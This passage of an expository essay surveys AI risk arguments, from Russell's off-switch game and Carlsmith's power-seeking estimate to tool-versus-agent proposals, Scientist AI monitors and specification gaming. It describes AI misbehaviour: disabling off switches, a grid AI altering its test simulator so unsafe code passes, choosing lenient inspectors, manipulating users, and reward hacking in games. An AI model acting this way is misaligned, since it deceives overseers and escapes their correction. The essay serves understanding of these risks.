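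These objections succeed against the claim that any rational system must become a maximiser. The better case for expecting agents is economic. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on maximisers and asks only whether people will build systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. He expects they will, because planning is useful for many tasks, and he thinks training might also produce it as a by-product. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and other means of acting, as an early attempt to build such a system on purpose.

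Carlsmith is not certain about this. He thinks collections of highly specialised systems might perform most tasks instead, without combining into an agent that plans and understands power. Advocates of task-specific AI hope for something close to this.

### What the objective leaves out

Russell's 2014 remark about optimisers setting variables left out of their goal to extremes explains why a nearly correct goal might still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital has 100 staff hours a day to split between treatment and cleaning, and a scheduling program scores only the number of patients treated that day. Each hour moved from cleaning to treatment adds fewer patients than the one before, but always adds some. A weak program that tries a handful of schedules might settle on 80 hours of treatment and 20 of cleaning. A program that finds the highest-scoring schedule chooses 100 hours of treatment and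 no cleaning, even if the last hour adds only a hundredth of a patient.

Both programs have the same flawed objective, and the more capable one does more harm with it. Not every omission has this effect. If the objective counted patients treated over a whole year, the program would keep some cleaning hours because infections would eventually close wards. An omitted variable is at risk of being neglected when it competes with the objective for time, money or materials and the damage doesn't reduce the score.

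### The off switch

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want and look to them for evidence. In *Human Compatible* he describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. As far as the assistant knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

- If it books at once, the average value is 10.
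- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the booking and lets Alice decide, she approves whenever the value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30. In the other 40% of cases she switches the assistant off, which is worth 0. The total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Letting Alice decide is worth 8 more than booking at once. The assistant wants what is best for her, and she will use the switch only when the booking would be bad for her, so the assistant has a reason to leave the switch alone.

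In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved this more generally. If the person always chooses correctly, and the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, deferring to the person is strictly better than acting or shutting down. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got further because their machine treats the person's decision as information about what she wants, which a shutdown caused by lightning would not provide.

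The benefit of asking disappears if the assistant is certain that the booking is worthwhile. If it believes the booking is worth between +5 and +60, it expects Alice to approve every time, so asking and acting are both worth 32.5. Any delay, or any chance that she will refuse by mistake, then makes acting without asking the better choice.

The advantage of deferring also disappears if the person chooses badly too often. With the original range, suppose Alice makes the wrong choice with probability e, however much is at stake. She then approves some bad bookings, which average −20 and make up 40% of cases, and rejects some good ones. Deferring is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, which falls to 10, the value of booking without asking, when e reaches about 0.31. If she is wrong more often than that, the assistant does better by ignoring her. Sometimes a machine should ignore a person's choice,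 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

For a machine whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they express the benefit of deferring as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Greater uncertainty raises the first term. If her choices don't depend on the value of the action, the first term is zero and the machine never gains by deferring.

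*The Off-Switch Game* shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't show how to build such a machine. Making the machine as unsure as possible about what a person wants would leave it of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In their game, the person's decision whether to switch the machine off is also its only source of information about what she wants. A more capable machine might disable the switch, learn what she wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

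The machine's beliefs also have to be reasonable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem so that nature draws the action's value from a probability distribution and only the person sees the result. If the machine starts with the wrong distribution, the guarantee can fail. An assistant that is sure a booking is worth between +5 and +60, when it is really worth −1,000, may bypass the person who knows the true value.

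### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith set out the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
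|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
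| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He puts the difficulty of building safe systems at 40%, rather than higher, for two reasons. Developers may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not one that would never seek power under any conditions, which he expects to be very hard to build. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless a system successfully hides them.

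The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that people design these machines and don't want to unleash a catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that companies would have strong reasons to avoid one. But companies differ in how careful they are, and once the less careful ones start using risky systems, their competitors face pressure to follow.

He also thinks people would have a fair chance of recovering after serious damage. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, a terrible loss that would not come close to ending human control. Governments might respond with bans or international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have so far refrained from cloning humans.

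Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on the number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. People may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises can produce a lower total for no good reason. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, although he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which may push his estimate up. The product also leaves out catastrophes that don't require all six premises to be true.

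The estimate is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who accepts the other figures but sees only a 10% chance that safe systems are much harder to build gets a total of about 1.3%. The breakdown also separates timing from danger, because only the first premise concerns whether such systems will be feasible by 2070. If we assume they will be, the 2021 figures give a risk of about 8% instead of 5%, so doubts about timing account for a fairly small part of Carlsmith's optimism.

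### A theorem about flawed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove part of what Carlsmith had estimated. They asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about her own preferences for the agent to be safe.

In their model, the designer's true preferences, r*, score every possible outcome between −1 and 1. She can't write them down completely, so the agent works from a proxy, r̂, which she fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment responds to its actions and follows the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only outcomes and not the actions that led to them. A designer can use such a proxy to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

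Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two situations. In one, an agent acts without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They call the best average score such an agent can get V₀. In the other, a superintelligent agent rearranges the world to maximise a score that has nothing to do with what people want. The best average true score in that case is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. The designer picks a safety threshold V† anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, inclusive, and anything below it counts as a catastrophe. This need not mean extinction. If she sets the threshold at V₀, doing slightly worse than the fallen robot is catastrophic.

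One example is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy goal is to have few outages and to pass regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the AI relaxes the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A less capable AI that changed the code at random would probably never get a change accepted.

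According to Theorem 1, if the agent's average true score is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true preferences. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and KL measures how different two such coins are.

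Take V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a million. Then

KL = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

As a simplified case, suppose all outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment lets the agent reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which one, so her proxy goal has to rank a good outcome first in every group. If 1% of outcomes are good, she needs about 2.3 bits of information for each of the million groups to raise the chance that its top-ranked outcome is good from 1% to 50%.

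2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many phone photos. The requirement is hard to meet only if outcomes are much less attainable or good ones are much rarer. With p at one in 10¹⁵, the same calculation gives about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

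That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the theorem depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in a hundred is good, about seven bits are enough to pick out a good one, even if describing it fully would take terabytes. The information could also come from sources other than the designer's instructions. Developers train language models on terabytes of text, much of which bears on what people want, although the proxy may still fail to capture this.

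### What if similar outcomes have similar value?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent. An agent told that everybody dying on a Tuesday is bad would therefore learn nothing about whether everybody dying on a Wednesday is bad. Human preferences are not independent in this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

Their Theorem 2 divides outcomes into categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true score, so the agent can generalise perfectly within it, but it learns nothing about other categories. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the highest attainability of any category. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a category or none of them, so a whole category is no easier to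 reach than a single outcome.

A different assumption gives a very different result. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being within the agent's reach. The chance that the agent can reach at least one is about 63%. If this is the most attainable category, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

Whether the outcomes in a category are possible or impossible together probably depends on the category. They may well be for a narrow one, such as a particular design for a power grid. But a capable agent could achieve some version of a broad one, such as everyone remaining alive and free, in almost any environment. The theorem is therefore a strong warning only if what people value divides into a very large number of unrelated categories, each usually out of reach, and Marklund and colleagues do not establish that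 it does.

### How limited ability can help

Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimise less hard. A number λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy relative to a penalty for departing from its harmless starting behaviour. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it comes closer to the full maximiser of Theorem 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some value of λ let the agent do better than V₀. This requires only that some of the harmless starting behaviours are sometimes better than others.

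In the hospital program's case, moving from 70 hours of treatment to 80 might help patients, even though moving to 100 would not. The theorem doesn't specify where to stop, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Developers already use rough versions of the idea when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, or when they stop training early.

This is not an argument for task-specific AI, because λ limits how hard a system optimises, not how many subjects it covers. AlphaGo covers one subject and optimises extremely hard within it, but it is safe because it can affect only games of Go. A scheduling program that controls a real hospital is also narrow, but the example of the neglected wards applies to it.

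Both catastrophe theorems also assume that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what the designer wants by asking questions and taking feedback as it works, which is close to Russell's proposal. They leave open how much that would help. Their results also don't settle how risky today's usual practice is, where a company finishes training a model and releases it with its parameters fixed. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though some researchers worry that it could behave as if it were.

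## 2012 to 2026: proposals to build tools instead of agents

Russell's remedy was an agent that accepts correction. A simpler idea is to replace the agent with equally capable software that would work out what to do and tell people, who would then decide whether to do it.

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building tools instead of agents in 2012. He helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. He declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), partly because it seemed to assume that a very capable AI would be an agent.

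His example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. The scores don't depend on whether the driver follows the route, so tricking the driver would not improve them.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead reports what A is, what it would probably cause and which other actions scored well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and so have it report A without carrying it out. IBM's quiz program Watson played *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score beside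 each.

He thought this "tool AI" could be as general as any agent and much safer. Building an agent, even one with a carefully designed goal, would still mean taking a huge risk on an untested theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the theory. A tool would let people examine each plan before acting on it, and it could help them work out how to build a safe agent later.

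Karnofsky also answered three objections he had already heard. The first was that a self-improving AI must be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. The second was that gathering data is a risky action. He replied that a tool could list the data it lacked and let people collect it. The third was that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This is a fair criticism of the institute, but it leaves tool AI dependent on someone being able to stop others from building agents.

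### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He argued that Google Maps makes the problem look easier than it is, because a road network is small enough to search with standard methods. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to get from first results to a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid people at problems like this would have to do much more than look up a route. It would have to do original research and write and run programs.

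A tool's answers can also be hard to explain. The full explanation for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a protein to cure a cancer, a biologist can't tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. People would have to trust such answers without checking them, unless the developers also scored the tool on how well its users understood it.

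Scoring a tool on its effect on users creates a new proxy. Yudkowsky gave a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and he believes this and kills himself. This ends the disease at no cost, and the forecast of an early death comes true. If the developers instead score the tool on whether things turn out well, it may score best by telling people useful falsehoods.

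He also doubted that software naturally tends toward giving advice. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook those that act without asking, such as the ones that reallocate a computer's memory or apply a car's stability control.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that removing the execution step leaves the problem of objectives in place. Developers still have to decide what a good answer is, and Karnofsky's P can be wrong in all the ways that Mickey's cauldron score was. The reply doesn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, because somebody still has to carry out a tool's bad plan, and people can test it first in a simulation or a laboratory.

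### Gwern's economic argument

In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen considered whether tool AIs would last, rather than whether they are safe. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he has since revised, argues that agents will outcompete tools because they earn more and learn better.

The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process makes the total time depend more on the other steps. Suppose a program drafts a contract in ten minutes and a lawyer checks it in ten. A program ten times as fast cuts the total only from 20 minutes to 11. Dropping the lawyer would have doubled the speed with the old program, but it makes the process 11 times as fast with the new one. So the faster the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, even if the program is somewhat worse than the lawyer at spotting mistakes.

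In some kinds of work, humans are too slow to be involved in each decision. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human accounted for half of the delay in each decision, a firm could never trade more than twice as fast, however much it sped up its software. He thinks this helps explain the collapse of Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software lost more than $400 million in 2012 before anyone worked out how to stop it.

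Human checking of a tool's suggestions may also become worthless. In "advanced chess", human-computer teams play one another. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked from moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who trust a tool tend to end up approving everything it suggests, and their approval then adds little except delay.

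His last economic point is that people usually prefer having a task done for them to getting advice on how to do it. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and most would be happy to arrive without driving. He acknowledges that law, fear of rare disasters or worry about hackers may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Gwern's technical argument

The technical half of Gwern's argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions. He proves this for the best possible systems. A tool is an agent whose only action is to communicate, so the best possible agent can always match the best possible tool by only communicating, and it does better when other actions help. But he admits that a real agent needs enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile.

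Gwern's stronger evidence is that a system that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that doesn't. Suppose engineers want to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. If they test at random temperatures, they need about a thousand tests. If they start at 500 and then test at 250 or 750 depending on the result, halving the range each time, they need ten. More generally, Gwern cites a result that, for a simple problem like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

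Some things are almost impossible to learn without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studies the collection has nothing to copy. It can make progress if it tries a movement itself, sees how close it came and then tries a better one. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which also exposed it to positions that the records didn't contain.

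But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. He includes the attention mechanism, by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and the choice of which photographs to train on next. These choices improve performance, but people don't lose control of a system because it gives more weight to one part of a picture. AlphaGo's self-play also involved many actions, all within games of Go. Karnofsky wanted to reserve action in the world for people, and much of the evidence in this half of the essay is about other kinds of action.

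The temperature example also fits Karnofsky's rule, because a person can approve ten tests in an afternoon. Approval becomes a burden when learning takes millions of trials outside a simulator, because it takes time. This is the economic argument, which is the stronger half of the case.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could lead to an agent even without market pressure. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using everything the owner has, that plan may be to run the tool itself as an agent, because the tool is the owner's most powerful resource.

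### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought both sides had the wrong picture of a very capable AI. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), begin with the research and development that produces AI systems. This work consists of tasks, which AI can automate. Drexler argues that as it does, developers will be able to produce new AI services faster and faster, until together the services cover everything a general agent could do. He calls this range of services "comprehensive" instead of "general".

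*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources and then stop. Some of these services may be agents, such as a system that drives a car, but Drexler sees no need for a single agent that improves itself and pursues a broad goal.

He sets out a scheme for engineering design that shows how this might work. For a town that wants a bridge, and with the building work added, it could go as follows:

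1. A conversation service asks what the town needs, such as how much traffic the bridge must carry and whether ships have to pass under it.
2. A specification service turns the answers into figures, perhaps a 200-metre span and a budget of £30 million. The town's engineers correct them.
3. A design service generates candidate bridges, simulates each in wind and flood, and scores them. It has a fixed allowance of computer time and can output only drawings and scores.
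4. Other services, ideally from competing developers, look for faults in the leading designs. The town picks one from those that survive.
5. A purchasing service orders the approved materials up to the approved sum, and construction services run the machines on the site. Sensors on the finished bridge show how it behaves, and developers use the results to improve the next design service.

None of these services has the goal of getting the bridge built. Bribing a planning officer would not raise the design service's score, which depends only on its drawings. Drexler adds that a service that put effort into anything outside its task would be less efficient, so developers who select for efficiency would reject it.

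Drexler applies the same reasoning to cancer research. Soares had worried about an agent that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects in search of a cure. Drexler answers that medical research involves many different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and allocating money, and that regulators, doctors and patients already oversee parts of it. Different services could do these jobs without anyone having to define human welfare for any of them.

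Drexler also proposes a way to stop AI advisers from manipulating their users. Suppose following a plan is worth 10 to a client and ignoring it is worth 0. A plain description persuades the client 40% of the time, and a frightening one 90%. If developers score the adviser on results, the plain description scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average and the frightening one scores 9, so training favours the frightening one. Drexler would instead score the advice on what happens if the client follows it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by frightening the client. He concedes that competition may undo this, since companies that sell advice profit from making it appealing.

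Drexler thinks a translation service could draw on knowledge of the whole world and still only translate. His services have task-specific uses and permitted actions, but their competence isn't necessarily narrow, so the safety argument for AlphaGo doesn't apply to them.

### When services add up to an agent

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the scheme with Drexler over several months and remained sceptical. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that it is hard to make individual powerful services safe, or to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a single agent.

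He argued in part that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He also noted that networks trained on a whole task at once were already beating systems that people had divided into parts.

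He also worries about whatever coordinates the services. Suppose that, instead of passing results between services itself, the town buys a manager service and scores it on how soon the bridge opens. The manager calls the others in a loop, reads their results and decides what to call next. It learns that each fault found delays the opening by a month and that one inspection service finds fewer faults than another, so it starts using the more lenient one. Every service has stayed within its limits, but the combination plans, acts and pursues a badly specified objective. That makes it an agent by the definition Bengio and colleagues use, although none of the services below the manager has become more dangerous.

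Ngo expects businesses to build such managers. If one system sets a company's strategy, another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has little reason to keep one. It may then connect the systems and give them a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered this threat more relevant than the others.

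Drexler disputes how strong the pressure is. He expects AI to take over tactical decisions, where speed matters, such as launching a defensive missile or making a trade. But strategy changes slowly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for very fast responses. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Without high confidence that the system's choices would match what people want, he argues, handing over increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits, so he expects senior people to keep their authority. That seems right about presidents and chief executives, but it is less reassuring about the levels below them, where most decisions look tactical and each is too small for anyone to insist on making it. In his summary of *Reframing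 Superintelligence*, Shah raises another gap. On Drexler's account, people would remain involved in the services that others use, but basic AI research could keep improving itself without them, so an intelligence explosion could still happen.

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but in 2023 he acknowledged that one general language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He saw this as compatible with his scheme, because developers can still assign such a model bounded roles, though he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought.

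### Scientist AI

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed starting from a broad model and removing its agency. They call the result Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world and has no stake in changing it. Companies train today's chatbots to imitate people and then to please them, whereas a Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to explain. For example, it would treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as evidence that someone wrote it, not as an established fact about the drug.

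The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose the question is whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. Theory A has a 90% probability of being correct and implies a 1% risk, while theory B has a 10% probability and implies a 60% risk. Weighting each risk by its theory's probability gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%.

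New evidence changes the weights. If a laboratory test gives a result that had an 80% chance under theory B but only 10% under theory A, B's probability rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%, and the estimated risk of liver damage rises to about 29%.

Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI for research, including research into how to build safe agents, and as a check on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if that probability were too high. With a limit of 5%, the software would stop an agent from prescribing this drug even before the test.

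The check requires someone to define harm when wording the question, which brings back part of the problem of unclear objectives. It also limits the risk of each action separately. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, so the check would have to judge whole plans as well as individual actions. An owner could also still make the check part of an agent by running it in a loop.

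Scientist AI gives up agency but keeps generality, which makes it close to the opposite of task-specific AI, although the two are sometimes grouped together. The same system would answer questions about drugs, bridges and contract law, and it would need that breadth to judge what another company's agent was about to do. AlphaFold's record is therefore no evidence that Scientist AI would work, and Scientist AI could fail without casting doubt on AlphaFold.

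In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to build it, with about $30 million from donors and more than a dozen researchers. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on existing open-source models first, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading commercial systems. Bengio said at the time that a system that checks an agent has to be at least as capable as the agent. A demonstration on smaller models can show that the method works, but checking the strongest agents would require the large version, which would cost far more than $30 million.

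### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a legal limit on AI systems in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, and that any two of these can be acceptable. For example, a driverless car has autonomy and skill at one task, while a chatbot that answers questions on every subject has generality and intelligence but does not act on its own. Aguirre would let companies build both, but would stop them from building a system that is strong in all three respects until they can show that people would keep control of it.

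He would enforce his proposal mainly by limiting computing power, because regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure autonomy. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the second limit equals roughly 100,000 such chips. At that speed, a training run would reach the first limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Since very few companies make advanced chips, he suggests that governments require them to build in controls, such as a licence that the chip's owner must keep renewing.

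For systems below the caps, he relies on liability and licensing. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems cause, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers whose systems clearly lack one of the properties would face lighter rules, which gives companies a financial reason to leave one out. Safety requirements would also increase with the number of properties, and a system with all three would need approval before training begins.

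A fixed cap on computing would permit more capable systems every year unless governments lowered it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Aguirre's three properties do not have this weakness. A workable liability law would have to cover customers as well as developers, because a developer may sell a general chatbot with two of the properties, and a customer can add the third in an afternoon by putting the chatbot in a loop with access to a bank account.

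### What each proposal gives up

| Proposal | Gives up | Keeps | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Action without human approval | Generality and intelligence | Users who check the advice |
| Comprehensive AI Services | A single system with one broad goal | Broad coverage, including some agents | How people connect the services |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Generality and intelligence | A sound definition of harm, and owners who don't put it in a loop |
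| Aguirre's proposal | At least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence | The others | Governments that enforce it |

Only Aguirre treats narrowness as a way to be safe in its own right, since a company can comply with his proposal by giving up generality. Karnofsky and Bengio want a system that covers every subject, and Drexler wants a collection of services that together do the same. Someone could accept everything these three argue and still see no reason to prefer task-specific AI to a general system that only gives advice.

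The proposals also differ in who has to exercise restraint. Tool AI depends on restraint from millions of users, each of whom saves time by checking less, while Aguirre's proposal requires it only from a few governments and chip makers. A separate campaign asks governments to prohibit superintelligence.

### Gwern's prediction and the agents on sale

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. ChatGPT, which became popular in 2022, was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool because it answered questions and left any further action to the user. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. The following month Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By December, Anthropic reported that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In 2026 agents were among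 the leading AI companies' main products, and sales continued after incidents in which agents broke into outside organisations.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a shorter version of Gwern's explanation: companies make their models into agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It also claims that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever the engineers intend. The sales figures support only the first claim, by showing that customers will pay for agents. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training produces unwanted drives.

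The design of these products shows the pressure on a small scale. Operator asked for confirmation before it placed an order. By default, Claude Code requires the programmer's approval before it runs a command that could change something, which makes it a tool at the points where Karnofsky wanted one. But it also has a setting, with the word "dangerously" in its name, that skips these requests. Programmers who have been approving commands without reading them have an obvious reason to turn it on.

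The evidence on learning is more mixed. The first large language models became broadly capable by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing what to read or acting in the world. This would have surprised anyone who took Gwern to mean that a tool could not become so capable. Gwern had considered the risk that a tool might contain a dangerous planner mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

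In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training by trial and error, with rewards mainly for correct answers, had raised its experimental model R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. This supports the technical half of the argument for agents, since the model did much better after practice than it had from imitation alone. But the finished model still only answered questions, so the result also supports Karnofsky's view that people can use an AI's intelligence without letting it act for them, though they have mostly been willing to let it act.

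The success of tools may have sped up the development of agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models which plan well but don't act have this effect, because once somebody works out how to build agents, the planning ability is ready for them to use. It suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. The argument about planning ability fits what happened in 2025, when companies turned chatbots into agents largely by giving them access to a browser or a command line and training them to use it. The recommendation is harder to accept, because although weak agents would give people practice in dealing with failures, speeding up agent research would also bring forward the systems that Karnofsky, Bengio and Aguirre hoped to delay, and nobody has shown that the practice would be worth the lost time.

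## 2016 to 2026: wrong objectives in experiments and in the world

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, without having to finish the race.

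Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of such cases in 2018, and by 2020 it had about 60 entries. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues traced them to several kinds of mistake. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm flipped the red brick over instead. In another, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of an error in the simulator.

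Krakovna and colleagues thought the underlying fault in the last example was a false assumption that the designer never noticed making. Real physics has no bugs, but the same fault can occur outside a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a traffic system whose designer takes it for granted that the road network's software has no security holes a clever agent could find. In 2026 OpenAI's engineers relied on a similar false assumption about their own software.

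A list of these cases can't show how common the problem was, because nobody counted the agents that learned what their designers intended. It is better evidence that the mistakes are easy to make and hard to foresee. Krakovna and colleagues expected better learning methods to make the problem worse, because they can find intricate loopholes that poorer methods would miss.

### Pushing a learned score too far

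Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They use its scores as a proxy for helpfulness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a system optimises hard for such a proxy.

Gao and his colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation went on, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell.

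The simplest method they tried was to have a model write n answers and let the proxy pick its favourite. The improvement in true quality then followed a simple curve:

improvement = d(α − βd)

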